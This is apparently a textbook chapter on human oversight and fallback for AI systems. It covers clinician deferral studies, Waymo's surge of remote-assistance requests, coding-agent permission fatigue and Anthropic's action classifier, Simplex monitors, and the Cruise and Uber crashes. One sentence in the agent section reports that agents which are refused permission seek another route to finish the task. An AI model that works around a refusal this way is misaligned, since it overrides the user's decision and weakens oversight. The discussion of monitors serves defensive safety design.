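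*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested CoDoC's assumption that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. In an online study based on 45 real cases, 259 clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of a model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others.

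The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so that it would resemble an imperfect real system. The table covers only the conditions for which the system judged the prediction potentially harmful.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
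| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The second row shows automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions. They had required every clinician in the deferral group to confirm that the message expressed no opinion, but this evidently did not prevent the extra missed treatments.

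With AI, the share of treatments missed rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among those who had not. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors. The study was also online, without the pressure of a hospital ward.

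If the effect is real, it can make deferral the worse choice. Suppose a model misses 38 percent of needed treatments in some group of patients, and old records show that clinicians miss 31 percent. With no penalty for asking, the rule would send these patients to clinicians. But if the deferral message causes the clinicians to miss 42 percent, the patients would have been better off with the model. Developers therefore need to measure $e_H$ with the deferral system in place.

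What people are told about a deferred case also matters. In a wildlife conservation task, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that telling people the system had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. Choosing what to show people improved the combined human-AI result.

Another option is to have people decide before they see the software's output. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's output, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software had flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This prevents the software from influencing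 the first decision, but it saves no reading time, and the senior readers could still rely on the software too much.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses remote human assistants to answer requests from its cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply.

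A total of 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. The company detected dark traffic signals as early as noon but reports no notable trouble with them in the first hours. At about 5 PM, requests from the cars began to rise far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

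The vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, about two per vehicle. The figure counts stops rather than stranded cars, although the county transportation authority, SFCTA, mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" in its summary of a later city hearing. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, so the figure does not measure how often dark signals stopped its cars. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the rest, about 60.

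*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service, because stuck cars stay in the road until someone helps them.

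### Why the requests came together

Staffing for escalation usually depends on requests being spread out. Suppose each of the 829 cars sends a help request once every 25 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons. About 33 requests then arrive each minute, and the number rarely rises far above that by chance. A power cut breaks this pattern because it gives all the cars a common cause for requests. The cars also run the same software, so a situation that makes one car uncertain will probably make the others uncertain too.

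If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If each of 829 cars sends a request every four minutes, about 207 arrive each minute and a queue forms. The 30 seconds and four minutes are invented, but the number of assistants comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reported about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, two months after the power cut.

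The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car drives for four minutes between requests, 560 moving cars send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can clear. The other 269 cars are standing still, each for just under two minutes at a time. If half of the assistants are busy with other cities, the remaining 35 can clear only 70 requests a minute. Then 280 cars are moving and 549 are standing still, each for almost eight minutes at a time, roughly four times as long as with all the assistants available.

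This also changes the deferral rule, because the cost of asking, $c$, includes the wait, which depends on how many other cars are asking. A check that is sensible for one car can be harmful when hundreds make it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced its confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so many of the checks may have been unnecessary.

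Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the hypothetical example, halving the requests to about 104 a minute would bring them within the assistants' capacity. Alternatively, increasing the number of assistants from 70 to 104 would let them handle all the original requests. At the city hearing, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems, but it would not disclose the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles.

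Both software changes specifically address dark signals, but the next shared cause may be different. SFMTA is concerned about earthquakes and wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies have tested with the city. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that Waymo issued another recall in November 2026, partly because its cars had trouble at manually controlled intersections. Police had also directed traffic by hand during the power cut.

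Critics said the event was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time." Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises problems that more staff would not solve. Some cars blocked others, so assistants may need to free them in a particular order. A wider failure of the wireless network could also have cut the cars off from the assistants, and the cars would then have needed a way to stop safely without help.

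An assurance case might claim that every request receives a reply within 30 seconds. Response times from ordinary days would support this claim only for ordinary days. The possibility that a shared cause produces a surge of requests is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the claim. To address it, the company would have to test the whole system under a surge, for example with the mock disaster drills that Koopman recommends.

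### A wrong answer about a school bus

Even a prompt reply can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

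The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo. There was no crash. Waymo had announced a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after earlier incidents with school buses.

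The car had acted correctly before it asked for help, and the reply led it to make a mistake. Waymo describes its assistants' replies as advice that the driving system can use or reject. That safeguard is weak in a case like this because the car asks when its sensors and software have not settled the question, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that an assistant who supplies a fact such as a traffic light's colour is in effect doing part of the driving.

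A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for about a minute, while a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death. A company could require a second assistant to confirm any "No" to this question, although a poor camera image could mislead both.

Senator Edward Markey's office cited the incident in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on letters to seven companies that operate driverless vehicles. Every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and none would disclose how often assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has enough staff for a surge in requests.

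The report also compares latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. Average one-way figures ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds:

- Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its assistants.
- May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500.
- Nuro gave 200 milliseconds.
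- Motional gave 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 in the other direction.
- Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds.
- Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 3.75 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay matters to someone steering the car remotely, but much less when the car is stationary and an assistant needs several seconds to look at a picture and answer. Latency seems unlikely to have contributed to the mistake in Austin, a possibility the report raises, because the bus was standing still and the assistant was in the United States. The delays in San Francisco lasted minutes and came from too many requests, so it would be more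 useful for regulators to collect the time from request to answer on the busiest day.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write software escalate much more often. Many agents built on language models ask the user's permission before they run commands, delete files or install programs. People then often stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

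Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. At some point, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

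Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so, as with the deferred patients, people did worse on the cases where their help was most needed.

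Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it used the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with their own work. In real use, people approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests entirely, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

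*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

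Sometimes even a full description of the action would not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information a user needs may lie outside the action itself. Suppose an agent copies customers' addresses into a draft report and an hour later asks to publish the report. Publishing is a normal step, and the request doesn't show that the report contains the addresses. Refusing permission may not settle the matter either, because agents then look for another way to finish the task, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. This is a problem if the user objected to the purpose and not just the method.

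People seem to review more carefully when they get fewer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may concern quality rather than safety, however. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

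Anthropic's automatic check similarly lets most actions proceed and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. The check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

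A company legally required to provide human oversight could technically comply even if its reviewers caught only one dangerous command in 20. To test them, it could use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous, both at the start and late in a long session. The share of these requests that reviewers refuse would be direct evidence for an assurance case, unlike a log of approvals.

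## Automatic fallback when there is no time to ask

A person needs at least a few seconds to review a request and answer it. A car at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in five seconds, so it may collide with something before a remote assistant has looked at the camera image. Engineers build an automatic response into the system for such cases, as with the dead man's handle on a train.

### The Simplex design

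The Simplex design lets engineers use a controller that performs well but that nobody can fully check, such as a large neural network. It adds two simpler parts, a backup controller and a monitor. The backup controller does little more than keep the system safe, for example by braking in a straight line, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it works. The monitor watches the system and switches to the backup controller when necessary.

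The monitor has to switch early enough, because even a perfect braking controller cannot help a car that is two metres from a wall at 15 m/s. A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of recoverable states, and suppose the monitor checks the system every $\Delta$ seconds. In state $s$, the learned controller may stay in charge only if

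$$\text{Reach}(s,\Delta) \subseteq \mathcal{R},$$

where $\text{Reach}(s,\Delta)$ contains every state the system could pass through before the next check, whatever the learned controller does. If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule ensures that it is still in one at every later check, so the simple controller can always take over in time. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the learned controller.

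The car in the earlier braking example takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7.5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If a stationary lorry is 60 metres ahead and the car holds its speed, the latest safe time to switch is

$$\frac{60 - 22.5}{15} = 2.5 \text{ seconds from now}.$$

A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds must allow for what the learned controller might do between checks. If that controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the car could be 1.5 metres closer to the lorry at the next check and need 23 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when it measures less than 24.5 metres. After 2.3 seconds the distance is 25.5 metres, so the learned controller can continue. After 2.4 seconds it is 24 metres, so the simple controller takes over and stops the car 1.5 metres from the lorry.

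The calculation depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road where the car slows half as quickly, it needs 37.5 metres to stop, and the latest safe time is 1.5 seconds from now. A monitor set for dry roads would still switch after 2.4 seconds, and the car would hit the lorry at about 10 m/s. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but the monitor would then brake needlessly on dry days.

### What the argument for a monitor must show

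Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for arguing in an assurance case that a monitor makes a learned component safe enough to use. Their report, produced by the consultancy Adelard for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of a sensor that relies on machine learning. Engineers must first find an operating region that is safe, useful, and easier to describe and check than the learned component. The main claims, with examples of defeaters, are as follows.

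| Subject | What the engineers must show | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor notices when the system is about to leave its permitted region | The system can leave the region in a way that the monitor does not measure |
| Reaction time | The monitor finishes its checks and the recovery action takes effect in time | The checks sometimes take too long |
| Independence | No single cause disables both the sensor and the monitor | Both rely on the same camera images |
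| Fallback state | The recovery action returns the system to a safe condition | An oversensitive monitor triggers the action so often that it creates new dangers |

For detection, the template divides the monitor into three kinds of "guard". An environment guard checks for conditions in which the sensor performs badly, such as darkness, or for inputs unlike the training data. A health guard checks for signs that the model is unstable. It might repeatedly alter the features that most influenced a prediction and count how often the prediction stays the same. If the model still predicts "pedestrian" for 70 of 100 altered images, the confidence is 0.7. A behaviour guard checks the component's outputs against fixed rules, such as a lower speed limit in bad weather.

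Bloomfield and colleagues warn that one guard cannot replace another. A model may give the same wrong answer to every altered version of an unfamiliar image, so this kind of health guard would not detect that the image was unfamiliar. A behaviour guard can miss problems too, because a tiny change in a learned component's input can change its output greatly without taking it outside the permitted range.

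Some checks are too slow to use while driving. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* cites an uncertainty check for a steering network that runs the network 128 times. If the runs were consecutive and took 10 milliseconds each, the check would take 1.28 seconds, about half the time available in the lorry example.

Independence is often the hardest claim to support. If five sensors are each right 90 percent of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.1 percent of the time. If all five also fail together in 2 percent of situations, perhaps because an object was missing from all their training data, the vote's error rate rises from 0.9 to 2.8 percent. A braking monitor that gets its distances from the learned sensor has the same weakness, because when the sensor misses a lorry, the monitor's data also show an empty road.

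Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for the guards and recovery actions in their example, because these parts need more assurance than the sensor. Conventional software makes it easier to show that the recovery action works as designed, but engineers still have to show that the design leads to a safe state.

### Minimal risk conditions

For a driverless car, the fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, such as being parked off the road. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, and means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Safety is outside that document's stated scope. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the risk in this condition need not be minimal.

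No single fallback state is safe everywhere. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing, and it can delay an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move, which is safe only if nobody is in the way. The template from Bloomfield and colleagues lists several recovery actions, including correcting course temporarily, continuing at reduced speed, halting, and returning to the start. A system needs information about its surroundings to choose among these actions, but it may have just lost the ability to perceive those surroundings correctly.

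### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It ran her over and stopped, then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman assembled a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

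| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predictions are consistent with a collision between the woman and the other car, but its software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
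| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The technical report, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, concluded that the taxi could have avoided the woman entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent blamed the dragging on three errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. It had classified the collision as a side impact.

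Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have helped. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The main report was written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). This is a reason for caution about the report's emphasis on the other driver, including its claim that the accident would not have happened without that driver. Koopman accepts this claim as "narrowly true" but replies that a driverless car must be able to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes.

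The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval to move again. A simple version of this rule would keep a car still after any collision until a person had assessed the scene, so the car would not have to identify correctly what it had hit. Some minor collisions would block a lane for several minutes, and the rule would need exceptions, such as for a fire.

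The degraded mode did limit the harm. Its software recognised only that the car was not moving as expected, not that a person was under it, but this was enough to end the manoeuvre. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Unlike the Cruise taxi, which began its fallback too soon, an Uber test car responded too late. It killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

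With the brakes from the lorry example, a car at that speed needs about 37 metres to stop, so the latest safe time to switch to a braking controller was about 1.8 seconds before impact. By then the system had been tracking the woman for more than three and a half seconds. It did not use this time, partly because its classification of her kept changing. *Blind Spot*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. A simple monitor would only have needed to detect that something was moving into the car's path, without classifying it.

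The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then waited a second because Uber's developers had added a delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. *Blind Spot* reports that the system alerted the human operator only after this delay, about 0.2 seconds before impact.

The system was designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer avoid. It relied on the operator, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had started emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact, even with a half-second delay in the brakes, it would have hit her at about 26 mph, with less than half the energy.

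The concern about false alarms was reasonable, but Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy. In terms of the Simplex design, Uber had disabled an existing simple controller while testing a complex one. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again. It also told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

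The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A person who has watched a car drive itself for many hours without incident is a poor fallback in an emergency that lasts a second.

Together, the crashes suggest that how much evidence a system needs before it acts should depend on the action. Fairly weak evidence can justify braking, because the system can release the brakes if the alarm proves false. Moving a car that has just hit something can make an injury much worse, so it should require strong evidence that nobody is in the way.

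### Flooded streets and a fleet-wide fallback

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas slowed at a flooded section of road but drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the recall documents include a warning that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop", according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) explains that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

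On 18 November 2026, driverless cars caused problems in San Francisco by stopping. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a storm had flooded two lanes of the street and that at about 10:20 AM a Waymo car stopped in front of the water, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He suspected that too many people were calling at once, which would resemble the surge of requests during the December 2025 power cut.

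Stopping before deep water protects the passengers, but several stopped cars can block a street that other drivers need. Waymo therefore also used a fleet-wide fallback, suspending its service across the Bay Area. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that riders saw the notice in the app shortly after 11 AM. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them.

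A suspension can use information that a single car lacks, such as weather forecasts and warnings from the city. It also keeps new trips from adding to the congestion. It does little for a car that is already surrounded by water, so each car still needs its own fallback.

The fleet also has a latest safe switching time. If the longest remaining trip takes 30 minutes and the drive back to the depot takes 20, the company must suspend service at least 50 minutes before the streets become impassable. On 18 November, the notice to riders appeared about 40 minutes after the car had stopped on Oak Street. Waymo acted earlier on Sunday 22 November, when it announced a pause from 4 AM the next day, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

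An early suspension prevents rides that the cars might have completed safely, and some passengers may drive themselves instead. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater on the morning of 18 November. The suspension probably did less harm in the following week, because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

### Systems that cannot stop

Unlike a taxi, an aircraft can't stop and wait for help, so its simple controller must be able to complete a flight, or at least keep the aircraft stable until a pilot takes over. The set of recoverable states also depends on the surroundings. Suppose an airliner loses all engine power at 10,000 metres and can glide 15 metres forward for each metre of height it loses. It can reach a runway up to 150 kilometres away, but its range is shorter if it has to turn or fly into the wind. If it must be able to survive such a failure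 anywhere on its route, the monitor has to track both the aircraft's condition and its distance to the nearest suitable runway.

Switching off a machine may endanger a patient under treatment. An infusion pump that stopped a vasopressor whenever its software failed would cause the sudden change of dose that Jia's redesigned sepsis model was meant to prevent. Holding the last dose and sounding an alarm is usually a better fallback. For an opioid painkiller, stopping is usually safer, because too much can stop a patient's breathing.

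Keeping a vasopressor dose unchanged is safe only for a limited time, because the patient's condition may change. If a nurse can take up to ten minutes to respond to the alarm, the developers need evidence that patients can safely stay on the same dose for that long, including patients whose blood pressure was already falling when the software failed.

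## Procedural safeguards

Procedural safeguards, such as training and checks, can catch mistakes that people make after the design is finished, when they set up a model for a new task, use it in the wrong conditions or change it. For example, an infusion pump that holds its last dose and sounds an alarm is a good fallback only if the nurse knows what the alarm means and someone has tested it since the last software update.

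### Guided interfaces and open data

Varshney and Alemzadeh propose two procedural safeguards for machine learning. Software for building models should guide its users, who are often not specialists, and warn them about mistakes. Developers should also open their code and data to public audit.

Developers can easily make mistakes when setting up a prediction problem. In IBM's model of staff resignations, they labelled people who had resigned as leavers and everyone still employed as stayers, but the task was to predict resignations over the next six months. If 3 percent of 10,000 current employees are about to resign, 300 of the stayers have the wrong label. Software that prompts developers for the prediction period could detect this error and recommend using staff records from at least six months ago, for which the outcomes are known.

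The evidence on warnings is mixed and comes from people using models rather than building them. One warning helped people correct the price of an unusual apartment when they could see the model's formula, but clinicians missed more treatments even after confirming that a deferral message expressed no opinion. The apartment warning may have worked better because it pointed to the specific problem when people were making the decision.

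Open code is now common, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that it is not enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its data. They studied loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Using surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, which an auditor could not tell from the code alone.

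Open data has been less successful, partly because data are often a company's main asset and privacy law limits what companies can share. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only if no other party gets access and they delete the data afterwards. An outside auditor therefore cannot repeat the check on the same records.

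Auditors can sometimes test a program without access to its code or training data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of commercial programs that classify faces by gender, using their own collection of photographs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent for Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 percent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent. This comparison is some of the best evidence that a public audit can change a product, although it was not a randomised trial and the companies may have tuned their programs to similar photographs.

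### Triggers, people and records

A procedure needs an event that starts it, someone who must act, and a record that others can check.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | A version is ready for release | Testers who did not build the model | Test report, including where the data came from |
| Training and warnings | A new user starts, or a case falls outside the stated conditions | The hospital or operator | Training log; warnings that users overrode |
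| Approval of updates | The developer wants to change the model | The developer under an agreed plan, or the regulator | Version history with test results |
| Monitoring after release | A safety measurement crosses its threshold | The developer's safety team | The measurements and the claims they affect |
| Incident reporting | The system causes or nearly causes serious harm | The developer or operator | Report to the authority and the findings |
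| Withdrawal | Nobody can make the system safe while it stays in use | The developer or the authority | List of affected units and past decisions |

Independence matters for both test data and testers. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, notes that developers often take validation data from the training set, but that test data should be completely separate. The developers of the braking system SMIRK used an independent test team. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating rare events, such as a novice surgeon's wrong command, to find where the robot needs a fallback.

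Withdrawing a model depends on the records from the other procedures. If a hospital learns that version 3 of its X-ray model missed small tumours, it can protect new patients by switching back to version 2. It must also use its records to find everyone whose X-ray version 3 cleared. Developers of open-weight language models can't withdraw them this way, because users keep the copies they have downloaded.

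### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer may need the regulator's permission to release an improved version of a medical model. If every update requires a new application, patients may have to wait for a correction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original application, so the manufacturer can make them without applying again. The FDA published its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

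Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of such a plan: the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For an X-ray model, the manufacturer might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The method could require each version to find at least 95 percent of tumours in a fresh set of images, with separate results for each scanner. A version that failed would not be used. If the manufacturer wanted the model to detect fractures as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan covers only tumours.

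If a plan lets the tumour detection rate fall by up to half a percentage point from one version to the next, ten updates could lower it from 95 to 90 percent without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum rate prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images for each update, as with any repeated acceptance test.

Some developers let a model keep learning from the cases it processes in use. According to ONR's report, such a model's behaviour can change over time and become unsafe. The report is based on the assumption that models stop learning before release. A change control plan suits updates that someone releases deliberately, with time to test each one.

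A plan of this kind is not triggered when only the model's surroundings change. If a hospital changes how it uses its portable X-ray machine, for example, a model could become less accurate without anyone updating it, and only monitoring would reveal the problem.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, published in April 2020, is a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, including driverless cars. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard deals with the quality of the safety argument. It does not prescribe particular technology or tests.

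Under the standard, companies should keep checking the argument with safety performance indicators, which measure safety rather than business goals such as a smooth ride. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian, from lagging ones, such as collisions. Its definition ties each indicator to a threshold and to a claim in the safety case. Edge Case Research (2020), a company that worked on the standard, says indicators should test whether the assumptions in the safety case are true as well as whether the vehicle behaves safely.

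Suppose a car has a camera and a laser sensor, and its safety case contains these claims:

1. The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 metres.
2. The laser sensor also misses at most 1 in 1,000.
3. The two sensors fail independently, so both miss at most one pedestrian in a million.

The indicator for the first claim is the share of laser-detected pedestrians that the camera missed. In one rainy week, the fleet's laser sensors detect 50,000 pedestrians and the cameras miss 120 of them, although the threshold allows only 50. Nobody is hurt, because the laser sensors detected all 120. But the first claim is false in these conditions, and the calculated rate at which both sensors miss a pedestrian rises to 2.4 in a million.

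The safety team records the breach as a defeater of the first claim, which reopens the third claim and everything that depends on it. The team then looks for the cause. If the cameras fail to recognise people under umbrellas, the company can retrain the model, or exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain until it has done so. It could also accept a higher miss rate if the rest of the safety case has enough reserve. Raising the threshold to 3 in 1,000 without revising the third claim would stop the alarm but leave the safety argument unsound.

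This indicator cannot detect pedestrians that both sensors missed, so the danger may be greater than the breach indicates. The sensors' failures may not be independent, because umbrellas might interfere with both. The company could check for pedestrians missed by both sensors by having people label a random sample of recordings.

A small fleet also has to choose between false alarms and late ones. With 2,000 pedestrians a week, a camera exactly at the limit misses two on average. If the alarm sounds at five misses, it will sound by chance in about 5 percent of weeks. But if the true miss rate doubles, it will sound in only 37 percent of weeks. Combining ten weeks of data would almost certainly reveal the doubling, but the cars would have driven with the fault for those ten weeks.

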